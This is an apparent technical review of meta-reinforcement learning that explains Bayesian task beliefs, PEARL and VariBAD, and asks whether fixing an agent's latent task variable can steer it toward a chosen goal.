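# Latent task variables in meta-reinforcement learning and fixing them to steer an agent

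## Hidden tasks, beliefs about them, and what it means to clamp one

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent must infer which task it faces from what happens when it acts. Some agents store their estimate of the task in a vector, called the latent task variable, which is an input to the part of the agent that chooses actions. To test whether this vector represents the task, an experimenter could overwrite it with the value for another task, hold it there, and see whether the agent pursues that task's goal. If it did, the experimenter would have a way to redirect the agent without retraining it. The result would also be some evidence, though not conclusive, that the agent stores its goal separately from the rest of its machinery.

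### Tasks and families of tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return, which is the total reward the agent can expect.

The usual mathematical description of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and usually a horizon, the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement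 Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates the definition with a racing game. The actions are steering, speed and braking; the state includes the track, the car's speed and the time since the start; and the reward is 1 for reaching the finish and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor below 1, the driver earns a higher discounted reward by finishing sooner.

In this literature, a task is an MDP. A family of tasks is a probability distribution over MDPs, which typically share their states and actions but differ in their reward function, their dynamics or both. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes training on such a family as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to a single task. The outer loop draws tasks from the family and adjusts the inner loop so that adaptation earns more reward. The survey gives the example of a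 robot cook that trains in many kitchens so that, in a customer's kitchen, it only needs to find out where things are. A trial is one stretch of interaction with a single task and may span several episodes. The environment resets between episodes, but the agent keeps its memory.

The running example is a very small family of tasks from *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019). An agent starts at the bottom left of a 5×5 grid. One cell is the goal, but the agent cannot see which. At each step it can move up, right, down or left, or stay where it is, and its moves never fail. It earns +1 for each step that ends on the goal and −0.1 for each step that ends on any other cell. After 15 steps the episode ends and the agent returns to the start, but the goal stays in the same place. A training trial lasts four episodes. Every cell is equally likely to hold the goal except those around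 the start. If that exclusion covers the starting cell and the three cells touching it, there are 21 possible goals and so 21 tasks, which differ only in their reward function.

An agent that knew the goal was in the far corner would need eight moves to get there. It would receive −0.1 for each of the first seven moves and +1 for the eighth, which reaches the goal. It would then stay there and receive +1 for each of the seven remaining steps, for an undiscounted return of 7.3. This return is a benchmark for an agent that does not know where the goal is.

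### The task as the hidden part of the problem

An agent that does not know its task faces a partially observed problem, because its observations leave out part of the full state. In the gridworld, the full state consists of the agent's cell and the goal's cell, and the agent sees only its own cell. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) describes the general case the same way, writing the full state as (s, w), where s is the ordinary state and w is the task. The agent observes s and the rewards. The environment draws w once, at the beginning, and never changes it.

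Because the hidden task doesn't change, this problem is easier than most partially observed ones. A robot tracking a person behind a wall has to allow for the person moving, so its old evidence becomes less useful over time. Evidence about an unchanging task stays useful, so the agent can keep adding to it.

What the agent can have, in place of w, is a belief: a probability for each task, given its experience so far. Call the belief b(w). After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

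b′(w) = b(w) · P(s′ | s, a, w) · P(r | s, a, s′, w) / Z

The update multiplies the old probability of each task by how likely the observed move and the observed reward are under that task. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all tasks, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the gridworld, moves have the same effects in every task, so the first likelihood cancels and only the reward changes the belief. The belief starts at 1/21 for every candidate cell. When the agent first steps on a candidate and receives −0.1, the probability of the task with its goal there drops to zero, because that task would have given +1, and the other 20 probabilities rise to 1/20 each. Once the agent receives +1, the probability that the goal is in that cell becomes 1.

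The agent's own policy does not appear in the formula because, as Humplik and colleagues show, it cancels out. The policy chooses actions from the history alone, without access to w, so its action probabilities are the same under every task. The same record of transitions therefore supports the same belief, whichever policy produced it. An experimenter who wants to steer an agent with the belief that goes with a particular task can build that belief from experience that a different policy gathered.

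An optimal agent needs only the current state s and this belief b, because how it reached them makes no difference to what can happen next. For each action, the probabilities of the next state and reward are averages over tasks with the weights b(w). The next belief depends only on b and the latest transition, by Bayes' rule. The pair (s, b) therefore has the Markov property and can be treated as the state of a larger, fully observed MDP, known as a Bayes-adaptive MDP. An MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, which here means a policy of the form π(a | s, b).

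When the number of episodes is fixed, the time left also matters, because exploring is less useful near the end. The argument also assumes that a task, once known, is fully observed. If the reward depends on what the agent did earlier, as in one of the environments Humplik and colleagues built, the policy needs further memory.

### Two ways to look for a hidden goal

The best policy for the larger MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy, which explores only as far as doing so raises later rewards. In the gridworld, stepping on one of 21 equally likely cells has an expected immediate reward of about −0.05, against −0.1 for a cell that the agent already knows to be empty. Both are losses, but the step is worth taking because finding the goal, or narrowing down where it can be, raises later rewards.

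Computing such a policy exactly is feasible only for tiny problems, because the planner has to consider every belief that might arise. Posterior sampling is the common shortcut. The agent draws one task at random from its belief, acts for an episode as if that task were the true one, updates the belief, and draws again. This requires only policies for known tasks, which are far easier to compute. The drawback is that the agent searches for the goal using a policy that assumes the goal's location is already known.

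Posterior sampling with one draw per episode explores the gridworld much less efficiently than systematic search. A posterior sampler takes a shortest route to the cell it has drawn. No such route is longer than eight moves, and the first move always lands on a cell that cannot be the goal, so the first episode rules out at most seven candidates. A systematic searcher can take a 15-step path that covers 14 candidates and leaves the other seven on a single shortest route to the far corner, along the bottom and right edges of the grid. In the second episode, it can follow that route and stop when it receives the reward, collecting as much as an agent that knew the goal from the start.

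This agrees with what Zintgraf and colleagues measured. Averaged over all goal positions, the Bayes-optimal agent matched the fully informed one from the second episode, while posterior sampling needed six episodes. Their trained agent, VariBAD, which feeds an approximate belief to its policy, matched it from the third. Humplik and colleagues saw the same contrast between trained agents in a task with a target hidden on a semicircle. Their belief-based agent searched as much of the arc as it could in each episode and did not revisit the parts it had already searched. PEARL, an agent that explores by posterior sampling, tried one spot per episode until it happened to pick the right one.

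### An explicit latent and a recurrent memory

This leaves open where in an agent the belief should be. In the gridworld, one could write down 21 probabilities. In most problems, nobody can list the tasks, let alone apply Bayes' rule to them, so the agent has to learn an approximation. VariBAD, for example, replaces the unknown task w with a small learned vector m, five numbers long in the gridworld, and trains it so that rewards and next states can be predicted from it. The policy then receives the current state and a distribution over m.

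The older approach gives the agent a memory and lets training determine what it stores. RL², which two research groups proposed independently in 2016, is a recurrent neural network. At every step, it combines the latest state, action and reward with its previous hidden state, a vector of perhaps a hundred numbers, to produce a new hidden state and an action. Training rewards it only for return over the whole trial. Whatever the network represents about the task has to be somewhere in the hidden state, mixed with anything else it needs to remember. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts RL², which encodes the task implicitly through recurrence, with VariBAD, which encodes its belief in a structured latent space.

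It is hard to tell a recurrent agent from a Bayes-optimal one by behaviour alone. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that agents with a trained memory act much as Bayes-optimal agents do on prediction and bandit problems (a bandit is a choice among levers with unknown payoffs), and that one system can approximately simulate the other. So a recurrent agent carries something like a belief about the hidden task, but the form of that belief is a problem for clamping.

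Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tested this on problems small enough for the exact belief to be known. They trained one network to translate the agent's internal states into exact beliefs and a second to translate beliefs back into internal states, and measured the error both ways. The first direction is the familiar test of decoding, and it proved to be weak evidence. Even an untrained recurrent layer passed it, because such a layer keeps a redundant record of the history, from which a strong enough translator can compute the belief. In the second direction, recurrent layers did badly even after training, including those of agents with near-optimal returns. A compact layer trained to predict coming observations and rewards matched the exact belief best. The second direction is the one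 that matters for setting the belief by hand, because if the belief does not determine the internal state, knowing which belief one wants does not settle which internal state to write.

A recurrent agent can also be steered by setting part of its hidden state. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents in the style of RL² on mazes and simple video games. They found that once an agent had adapted, its hidden state followed a closed loop that differed from task to task and recovered after a disturbance. They compared many loops with the corresponding routes to find the few directions in hidden-state space that tracked behaviour most closely. When they set those directions to their values for a solved maze and randomised everything else, the agent skipped its exploration and took the best route at once. The typical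 time to settle fell from about 250 steps to about 50. Randomising only those directions removed the benefit.

So the hidden state did contain task information that controlled behaviour, but locating it took a good deal of analysis. That information also kept changing, and freezing the whole hidden state at one point of the loop would stop the agent's memory along with its belief about the task. An explicit latent avoids most of these problems because the designers decide in advance which vector it is and where it enters the policy. It may also be more stable. When Zintgraf and colleagues trained gridworld agents on four episodes and then ran them for six, RL²'s return fell after the fourth, probably because its 128-dimensional hidden state drifted, while VariBAD's belief stayed stable.

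### The clamp, and three claims about it

An agent with an explicit latent normally recomputes it as experience comes in. To clamp the latent, the experimenter sets it to a chosen value and holds it there, whatever the agent observes. This fixes only the policy's information about the task. The network's weights don't change, and the policy still sees the true current state at every step. Setting the latent just once, at the start, would be a much weaker intervention, because the agent would correct it after the next few rewards.

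Suppose the gridworld's real goal is in the top left corner and the experimenter clamps the latent at the value for the bottom right. The environment still bases reward on the real goal, so the agent gets −0.1 for every step it spends at the bottom right. An unclamped agent would conclude from the first penalty that the goal was elsewhere and move on, but the clamp keeps the penalties from changing the latent. Because the environment reward and the clamped goal favor different corners, the experimenter can see which one the agent follows.

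The input an experimenter must supply depends on how the agent explores. A posterior sampler already acts on a single task code in each episode, so clamping resembles its ordinary operation, except that the experimenter chooses the code instead of sampling it. If a policy reads a whole belief over tasks, the experimenter must supply a confident belief, or the policy may keep exploring.

Three different claims can be made for a clamp that seems to work, and they are easy to run together.

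The weakest claim is that clamping the latent at different values changes the agent's behaviour. This is nearly guaranteed for any input the policy has learned to use, and noise in the latent could also produce it. The maze experiment of Li and colleagues establishes more for a recurrent agent, since the change was useful. But they wrote in the task the agent actually faced, so the experiment could not show what happens when the written-in task differs from the actual one.

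A stronger claim is that the clamp makes the agent pursue a chosen goal. In the gridworld, the agent would have to go to the bottom right corner and stay there even though it gets no reward there. Doing this once would not establish the claim, because the code might represent a fixed sequence of moves (right four times, then stay) that happens to end in the corner. Starting the agent from a higher row would test this, because the same moves would then end in the wrong row and the agent would need a new route to reach the corner.

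The strongest claim is that the latent is a goal slot, a variable that the rest of the agent uses to determine what to pursue, and that can change without affecting the agent's other abilities. An agent could satisfy the second claim but not this one. It might have learned 21 separate routines, one for each goal, and use the latent only to select among them. Or the latent might encode more than the goal. In VariBAD's general definition, m represents both the reward function and the dynamics, and the definition doesn't require them to occupy separate dimensions. In a family of tasks where both vary, changing m could change both a walking robot's target and the leg weight its policy is adapted to.

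The next sections test the claims in this order because each depends on the one before it. A latent that does not affect behaviour cannot direct the agent to a goal, and asking how an agent stores a chosen goal is useful only after we have seen it pursue one.

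## How PEARL learns a task code and acts on one sample of it

PEARL, a posterior-sampling agent, draws one task code from its belief at the start of each episode and acts on it until the episode ends. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) introduced the agent, mainly to reduce the experience that meta-training requires. The name stands for "probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL". Here, an embedding is a learned vector that summarizes the task.

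The agent has three main parts. The encoder turns context into a belief over task codes. The actor, or policy, takes the current state and a task code z and chooses an action. The critic, which is used only in training, takes the state, the action and z and estimates the future return.

### From transitions to a belief

The encoder reads one transition at a time. Given the state, action, reward and next state, it outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension of z. These define a Gaussian (a bell curve) over the codes that fit this transition, called a factor and written Ψ. The belief after N transitions is proportional to the product of their factors:

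q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Ψ(z | c₁) · Ψ(z | c₂) · … · Ψ(z | c_N)

A product of Gaussians is again a Gaussian, and in each dimension its variance σ² and mean μ follow from those of the factors:

1/σ² = Σ 1/σₙ²  and  μ = σ² · Σ μₙ/σₙ²

The belief's precision, the inverse of its variance, is the sum of the factors' precisions, and its mean is the average of their means weighted by precision. Suppose three transitions give factors with means 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and a variance of 0.5 each. Each factor has a precision of 2, so the belief has a precision of 6, a variance of 1/6 and a mean of (1.6 + 2.0 + 2.4)/6 = 1.0. A fourth factor with a mean of 3 and a variance of 50 would add a precision of only 0.02 and move the mean to about 1.007. The encoder can therefore discount an uninformative transition by giving it a large variance.

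The order of the transitions does not affect the product. Rakelly and colleagues chose this form because, in a fully observed MDP, an unordered collection of transitions is enough to identify the task. Bayes' rule also multiplies one term per transition, but PEARL's terms are learned approximations, and their Gaussian shape limits what the belief can express. The variance of the product depends only on the variances of the factors. If those variances are equal, means of −1, 1 and 3 give the same belief as means of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, even though the first set of transitions points to very different codes. The belief also has a single peak, so if the evidence fits two tasks whose codes lie far apart, the encoder can at best produce a wide bell curve that covers both codes and everything between them.

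*Context-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning for Robust and Adaptable Peg-in-Hole Assembly Tasks* (Shokry, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with a robot arm. The arm had to push a peg into a hole whose position was known only to within 4 mm, and each possible position counted as a task. The reward was the negative distance from peg to hole, so the same reward value was consistent with a whole circle of hole positions, including some that required opposite movements. Shokry and colleagues replaced the reward in the context with a measure of how far the last move had brought the peg towards the hole. In simulations where the hole's angle was also uncertain, the original PEARL succeeded in 10% of trials and the modified version in 90 to 100%.

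Before the agent has any experience in a task, its belief is the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The reinforcement-learning library garage, whose PEARL implementation derives from Rakelly and colleagues' code, replaces the prior with the product of factors once the agent has experience. If the prior were included as one more factor, the belief in the example would have a mean of 6/7 and a variance of 1/7. Reproducing a particular task code therefore requires knowing whether the agent includes the prior as a factor.

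### What shapes the code

Nobody gives the encoder the right code for a task. It learns from the critic's mistakes. For one transition, the critic's loss is

L_critic = [Q(s, a, z) − (r + γ · V(s′, z))]²

Here Q(s, a, z) is the critic's estimate of the return after action a in state s. The term in round brackets is a second estimate, the reward received plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value V of the next state. The gap between the two estimates is the Bellman error. In a family of tasks with different goals, the critic cannot make this error small unless z contains information about the goal, because the same action can bring a high return in one task and a low one in another. Training therefore adjusts both the critic's weights and, through z, the encoder's.

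A second term keeps the belief close to the prior p(z). The encoder minimises

L_critic + β · KL(q(z | c) ‖ p(z))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the belief differs from the prior, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In one dimension the divergence is ½(σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²). For the belief with mean 1.0 and variance 1/6 it comes to about 0.98, so with the default weight of 0.1 in garage the penalty is about 0.1. The penalty grows as the belief becomes narrower or moves away from zero. Recording a detail of the context pays only if it lowers the critic's error by more than it adds to the penalty, which should keep the encoder from memorising quirks of the training tasks.

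The PEARL paper writes this objective as R + β · KL in Equation 1 and describes it as a lower bound on a log-likelihood. Such a bound is maximised, so the KL term should be subtracted. The plus sign is correct only if R is a loss, as it is in the paper's training algorithm, which minimises the sum of the critic's loss and the KL term.

PEARL builds on soft actor-critic, which trains the actor to favour actions that the critic rates highly while keeping some randomness in its choices. The actor's loss depends on the code z, but its gradient stops at z, so it does not train the encoder. Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to maximise the actor's returns, and training it to reconstruct states and rewards, but found that training it through the critic worked better than either. The paper reports this in one sentence and plots no comparison, so it is hard to judge how large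 or general the advantage was.

This choice affects steering because the code contains whatever helps to predict value. In the gridworld, that would include the goal's position, since the value of each cell depends on its distance from the goal. But value also depends on the dynamics and on how well the current policy performs, and the loss doesn't train the encoder to represent these factors separately. Shokry and colleagues argue that codes that lie close together should produce similar behaviour, because the encoder learns from values. If so, a small error in a clamped code should change the agent's behaviour only slightly.

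PEARL also has no decoder to turn a code back into a reward function. An experimenter could rearrange the Bellman equation and estimate the reward as Q(s, a, z) − γ · V(s′, z), but the estimate would be sensitive to small errors in Q and V. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of about 1 per step, values approach 100, so a 1% error in either term is about as large as the reward. In practice, an experimenter can tell what a code stands for from the context that produced it or by watching the policy run on it.

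### Training on stored experience

Most earlier meta-reinforcement-learning methods were on-policy, so each update needed fresh experience from the current policy. PEARL's actor and critic instead learn off-policy from all the transitions stored for a task, including those that older versions of the policy collected. Its encoder receives only recently collected context, which is renewed every 1,000 training steps. This is because the encoder's context in a new task will come from the agent's current way of exploring, and old transitions may look quite different.

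During training, the agent starts each task with an empty context. It draws a code, acts on it and stores the transitions, repeats these steps several times, and then updates the networks on batches from many tasks. In a new task, it repeats the same cycle of posterior sampling, but the weights no longer change.

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six families of simulated walking and running tasks. Five families varied the reward. Two of these contained only two tasks each, moving forward and moving backward. The other three each had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, which differed in the target speed of a two-legged "half-cheetah", the target direction of a humanoid or the target location of a four-legged "ant". The sixth family varied the dynamics. Its goal was always to walk forward, but the walker's physical parameters differed across 40 training tasks and 10 test tasks.

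PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than RL² and two methods that adapt by updating the policy's weights. Its final returns were 50 to 100% higher in five of the six families. These returns exclude the two episodes in which the agent first explored each task to collect context.

Another experiment made exploration difficult by rewarding a point robot only when it came within a small radius of a goal on a semicircle. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes on average, and it achieved higher returns than MAESN, an earlier agent with a probabilistic task variable, using about a hundredth of the training experience. During training, both agents received an easier reward signal that reflected the distance to the goal everywhere.

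The researchers then changed one part of PEARL at a time:

- **Deterministic codes.** When the encoder output a single code instead of a distribution, the agent could not solve the semicircle task. Its only remaining randomness was in individual actions, which rarely add up to a purposeful trip to a new place.
- **Off-policy context.** Drawing the encoder's context from the whole store of old transitions lowered returns significantly. Using the same old batch for the encoder, actor and critic recovered part of the loss.
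- **A recurrent encoder.** Replacing the product of Gaussians with a recurrent network gave similar returns but slower training. Returns fell steeply when the actor and critic also learned from whole trajectories instead of shuffled transitions.

The first of these results concerns exploration, which a clamped agent doesn't need, so a deterministic code might work just as well for steering. The second suggests that PEARL's encoder, being a trained network, may give a poor code for context unlike the kind it learned from, whereas an exact belief wouldn't depend on which policy gathered the evidence. Computing a code from human demonstrations, for example, would carry this risk.

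The benchmark results are weaker evidence for PEARL's design than they first appear. In *Meta-Q-Learning*, Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) gave an ordinary off-policy agent a recurrent summary of its recent experience and trained it to maximise average reward over the training tasks. This agent did about as well as PEARL on four of the standard benchmarks, even though its summary was deterministic and depended on the order of events. Sampled codes therefore seem unnecessary for high returns on those tasks, and the semicircle experiment is better evidence for them. However, the summary in *Meta-Q-Learning* is a recurrent hidden state, which is harder to clamp than a PEARL code.

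### A code that already stays fixed

In garage's version of PEARL, the agent draws z before the first step of an episode and appends the same vector to every observation. New transitions go into the context, but they do not change z until the agent next updates its belief. Clamping z would replace only the draw at the start of each episode, so within an episode the policy would still act on a constant z, as it did throughout training.

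In the first episode of a new task, PEARL samples z from the prior. This z will usually represent some other task, but the policy acts on it for the entire episode. Low rewards cannot change the policy's behaviour during the episode, because its only inputs are the state and z. An agent whose z is fixed to one goal, in an environment that rewards another, is in the same position, except that its z is not corrected when the episode ends.

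Humplik and colleagues observed that PEARL tried one spot on the semicircle per episode, which fits this account. A code apparently sent the agent to a particular place, and the agent did not go elsewhere in that episode when it found no reward there. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that a clamp can make an agent pursue a chosen goal, since the codes were drawn at random and nobody had specified in advance where each should lead. Rakelly and colleagues did not set a code by hand in their experiments, though later researchers have devised ways to choose PEARL's codes from outside.

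PEARL can act on a code that is wrong for its task, but its actor updates combine states from each task with codes that the encoder inferred from that same task. This matters little if tasks differ only in their rewards, because the same states can occur in all of them. If the dynamics differ, the updates never teach the actor to control one robot's body with another robot's code. Clamping the code should therefore be safest in task families where only the reward varies.

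### What later work kept and changed

Researchers still often use PEARL for comparison. Hoppmann and Scholz identify slow exploration as its main weakness. It needs two episodes before it performs well, and on Meta-World, a harder benchmark, it solves no tasks until the third episode. Clamping the task code would avoid this weakness because the agent would no longer have to discover the task.

Some later systems infer a code as PEARL does but use a different learning algorithm. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) includes a PEARL-style baseline that imitates expert actions and has no critic. It multiplies Gaussian factors from earlier attempts to form a belief about the code, holds one sampled code fixed during each new attempt, and updates the belief after a failure. *MAVEN* (2026), a system for flying quadrotors, combines a probabilistic encoder with an on-policy learning algorithm and trains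 the encoder to make predictions. Its tasks differ only in the drone's dynamics, so fixing its code at a chosen value would change which drone the policy is adapted to but not the goal. An explicit latent task variable therefore doesn't always encode a goal.

*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* describes two other extensions, which address the kinds of task PEARL can represent. SiMPL learns reusable skills from stored data and meta-trains a high-level policy to combine them over long tasks. TIGR uses a recurrent encoder whose task representation can have several peaks. According to the same paper, PEARL-based methods work well when tasks differ in a quantity such as speed, but have trouble when tasks differ in kind or change over time.

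The largest group of successors trains on fixed datasets, and here researchers have abandoned PEARL's central choice of training the encoder on the critic's Bellman error. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace the change to FOCAL, which stops that error from reaching the encoder. The target in the error contains the critic's own estimates, and an encoder that follows them can become unstable on a fixed dataset. FOCAL instead trains the encoder to place contexts from the same task close together and contexts from different tasks far apart. A successor, CSRO, addresses the further problem that an encoder can learn to recognise the policy that collected the data instead of the task. The resulting codes could be clearly distinct for every training task and still be useless for specifying a goal.

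Jeong and colleagues point out that in nearly all of these methods, the policy trains only on codes that the encoder produces from training tasks. A task outside the training range can therefore yield a code the policy was never trained on, and a better encoder does not remove this limit. With a simulated ant, an offline version of PEARL scored 183 on directions within the training range and −31 on directions outside it, but with a humanoid its scores were nearly the same (688 and 687).

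Their own method, PLATO, trains the policy on artificial codes pushed outwards from the centre of the training codes. On the ant's unfamiliar directions, PLATO averaged 139 and CSRO, whose encoder design it borrows, averaged −17, though CSRO's results varied widely between runs. PLATO also had the highest average outside the training range in all eight families they tested, but its lead was narrow in some. For a PEARL agent without this training, the safest code to clamp is one its encoder would produce for a training task.

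## How VariBAD and supervised belief networks act on a whole belief

PEARL's policy acts on one sampled code, which does not show how sure the agent is. In one dimension, a sample of 0.5 could come from a belief spread widely around zero or from one concentrated at 0.5, and the policy would act the same way in both cases. Two other designs from 2019 give the policy the whole belief, so it can search while the belief is wide and go to the goal once the belief narrows. VariBAD learns its belief by predicting rewards, while the belief network of Humplik and colleagues learns from labels that describe each training task.

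### How VariBAD forms its belief

VariBAD's encoder is a recurrent network. At every step it reads the latest action, reward and state, updates its hidden state, and outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension of the task code m. These define a Gaussian, which is the agent's current belief. In the gridworld m has five dimensions, so the policy receives ten numbers for the belief, along with the agent's position. Because the encoder updates the belief at every step, the agent can drop a wrong guess as soon as a reward contradicts it.

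The encoder learns with the help of a decoder, which takes a code drawn from the belief and predicts the reward of a given transition. In the general design, the decoder also predicts the next state. It must make these predictions for the whole trial, including steps after the belief was formed, which is possible because training uses recorded trials.

A gridworld trial lasts 60 steps, according to the 2021 journal version of Zintgraf and colleagues' paper. The main text of the earlier conference version gives 45, which contradicts its own appendix. After five steps, the encoder must therefore summarize five transitions in a belief from which the decoder can predict the rewards of all 60.

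### The evidence lower bound

Ideally, training would maximise log p(τ), the log-probability that the model assigns to the states and rewards of a whole trial τ, given the agent's actions. That requires averaging over every possible code:

log p(τ) = log ∫ p(τ | m) p(m) dm

Here p(m) is the prior over codes and p(τ | m) is the decoder's probability for the trial under the code m. The integral is intractable. To get round this, write τ:t for the experience up to step t and q(m | τ:t) for the encoder's belief at that step. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average over codes drawn from the belief:

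log p(τ) = log E_q[ p(τ | m) · p(m) / q(m | τ:t) ]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. (For the numbers 1 and 0.01, the two values are −0.68 and −2.30.) Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

log p(τ) ≥ E_q[ log p(τ | m) ] − KL( q(m | τ:t) ‖ p(m) )

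The first term is high when the decoder can predict the trial from codes that the belief considers likely. Because each task is a Markov decision process, this term splits into separate predictions for each step:

log p(τ | m) = log p(s₀ | m) + Σ [ log p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, m) + log p(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, m) ]

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler penalty like PEARL's, but VariBAD compares the belief with a fixed Gaussian only at the start of a trial. After that, it uses the previous belief as the prior, so the penalty becomes

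KL( q(m | τ:t) ‖ q(m | τ:t−1) )

Suppose one dimension of the belief has settled at a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01. A penalty measured from the fixed prior would be about 2.3 at every later step and would push the encoder to become less certain again, but a penalty measured from the previous belief is zero while the belief stays the same.

Like Bayes' rule, VariBAD uses the old posterior as the new prior. An exact update would multiply that prior by the likelihood of the newest transition alone, but VariBAD's decoder scores the whole trial each time, so transitions that already shaped the previous belief count again.

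Zintgraf and colleagues tested the choice of prior in the journal version. With a fixed prior, the variance in the gridworld rose sharply after the agent found the goal, when it should have fallen, and returns on a semicircle navigation task were significantly worse. Removing the penalty made the variance collapse everywhere but lowered returns only slightly. The agents without a penalty still had to search for goals, so they must have represented their uncertainty in the means. Low variance is therefore not sufficient evidence that a belief picks out one task, because a code with almost no variance can represent "the goal is not in any of these cells" as well as a known goal.

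### Which loss trains which part

VariBAD's objective is the expected return plus a weight λ times the sum of the ELBOs at all steps of a trial. The policy depends on the encoder's output, so the reinforcement-learning loss could train the encoder too, but Zintgraf and colleagues usually prevent this. The encoder and decoder learn from the ELBO, and the policy learns from reward, treating the belief as part of its observation. This is faster and avoids having to balance the two losses. When they let both losses train the encoder, returns improved marginally on one ant task and fell significantly on another when the weighting was poor, and training took about 66% longer.

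PEARL's code reflects what helps to predict value, while VariBAD's reflects what helps to predict the environment, whether or not the policy can use it yet. The policy can ignore some of this information, so a successful prediction does not prove that the policy relies on the same dimensions as the decoder.

After training, only the encoder and the policy run in a new task, and no weights change. An experimenter can still run the decoder to inspect a belief.

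In the general design the decoder predicts both next states and rewards, but in the published experiments it predicted only rewards, both in the gridworld and in every locomotion family. Zintgraf and colleagues report that this worked better even for the walker, whose physical parameters vary from task to task. As a result, m was trained to encode information about the dynamics only where it helped to predict reward.

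### What the gridworld belief looks like

The gridworld is small enough to compare the decoded belief with the exact one. As the agent crosses the grid, the decoded probability of reward falls to zero for each cell it has visited and stays positive for unvisited cells. When the agent finds the goal, the predictions match the true reward function, the five variances drop close to zero, and the five means settle. In one representative trial, this happened after about 25 steps.

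The decoded probabilities are generally a little too high for unvisited cells. A likely reason is that the decoder learns from the steps agents take, and an agent that finds the goal stays on it. The training data therefore includes many rewarded steps on a goal cell, but only one or two unrewarded steps on an empty cell.

Predicting both the past and the future turned out to matter. Zintgraf and colleagues trained variants that decoded only part of each trial:

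- **Past only.** The decoder gave every cell a low probability until the agent found the goal. This is correct for the visited cells, and the loss never penalised the mistake about the others.
- **Future only.** Returns stayed high, but the decoder predicted rewards in some cells that the agent had already found empty. Agents seldom go back to such cells, so these errors cost little in training.
- **Next step only.** The beliefs contained too little information to guide the policy reliably.

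In the future-only variant, high returns did not guarantee that the decoded reward function was right, so reading an agent's goal from its decoder can give the wrong answer.

The standard agent comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy, but only four of its 20 training runs found the exact optimum, and none of RL²'s 20 did. The other runs left a few cells to search in the second episode, and those cells did not all lie on one shortest path. The size of the code made little difference once it had more than two dimensions, and even 1,000 dimensions lowered returns only slightly.

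### Locomotion, with PEARL and RL² for comparison

Zintgraf and colleagues then compared VariBAD with PEARL and RL² on simulated running and walking. The journal version covers six task families, with ten training runs for each method. Three families have only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards. The others vary a target speed, a target position or the body's physical parameters.

Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. VariBAD got higher returns than RL² in every task family except the one with varying target speeds, where their returns were about equal. PEARL began to do well in the third episode. When the task was to run left, it sometimes sampled the wrong code and ran right for the first two episodes. VariBAD changed direction within a few steps. Its latent changed just as quickly, and the latent's dimensions had opposite signs for the two directions.

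These comparisons favour VariBAD because they focus mainly on return during the first episode, which PEARL does not optimise. PEARL learned from far fewer training steps and took about 24 hours on the two-direction cheetah task, compared with 48 for VariBAD and 60 for RL².

On Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects, VariBAD succeeded in every test of reaching and pushing in its first episode. PEARL scored 38% on reaching and 71% on pushing after ten episodes, and RL² scored 45% and 87%, although those figures were taken from the benchmark's own paper, not rerun. On the much harder task of picking up and placing an object, VariBAD averaged 29%, because six of its 20 training runs learned the task and the other 14 learned nothing.

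RL²'s returns sometimes fell when a new episode began. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that in the target-speed task, once the cheetah is running at the right speed, that speed identifies the task, so the recurrent memory no longer has to store this information. Resetting the cheetah to a standstill then removes the cue. If this explanation is right, an agent's knowledge of its task can be stored partly in the state of its body. VariBAD is less prone to the problem because the ELBO trains its latent to represent the task throughout the trial.

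### Learning the belief from labels

VariBAD has to discover for itself how tasks differ. Researchers usually design the family of tasks, however, and so they know which task each training trial uses. Humplik and colleagues use this knowledge as a label. Their agent has a separate recurrent belief network, which reads the experience so far and predicts a label h. Its loss is

L_belief = −log b(h | τ:t)

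where b is the probability the network gave to the correct label. A new task requires no label, because the network has by then learned to infer one.

Training on this loss is enough for a network to learn Bayesian inference. Suppose the gridworld agent has found 14 candidate cells empty, leaving seven. Across many training trials with this same history, the goal is in each of those seven cells equally often. A network that gives each cell a probability of 1/7 has an average loss of ln 7, about 1.95, and any other prediction has a higher loss. In general, the true task of a trial is an exact sample from the posterior given that trial's history, so a sufficiently flexible network trained on such samples approaches the true posterior without anyone computing it.

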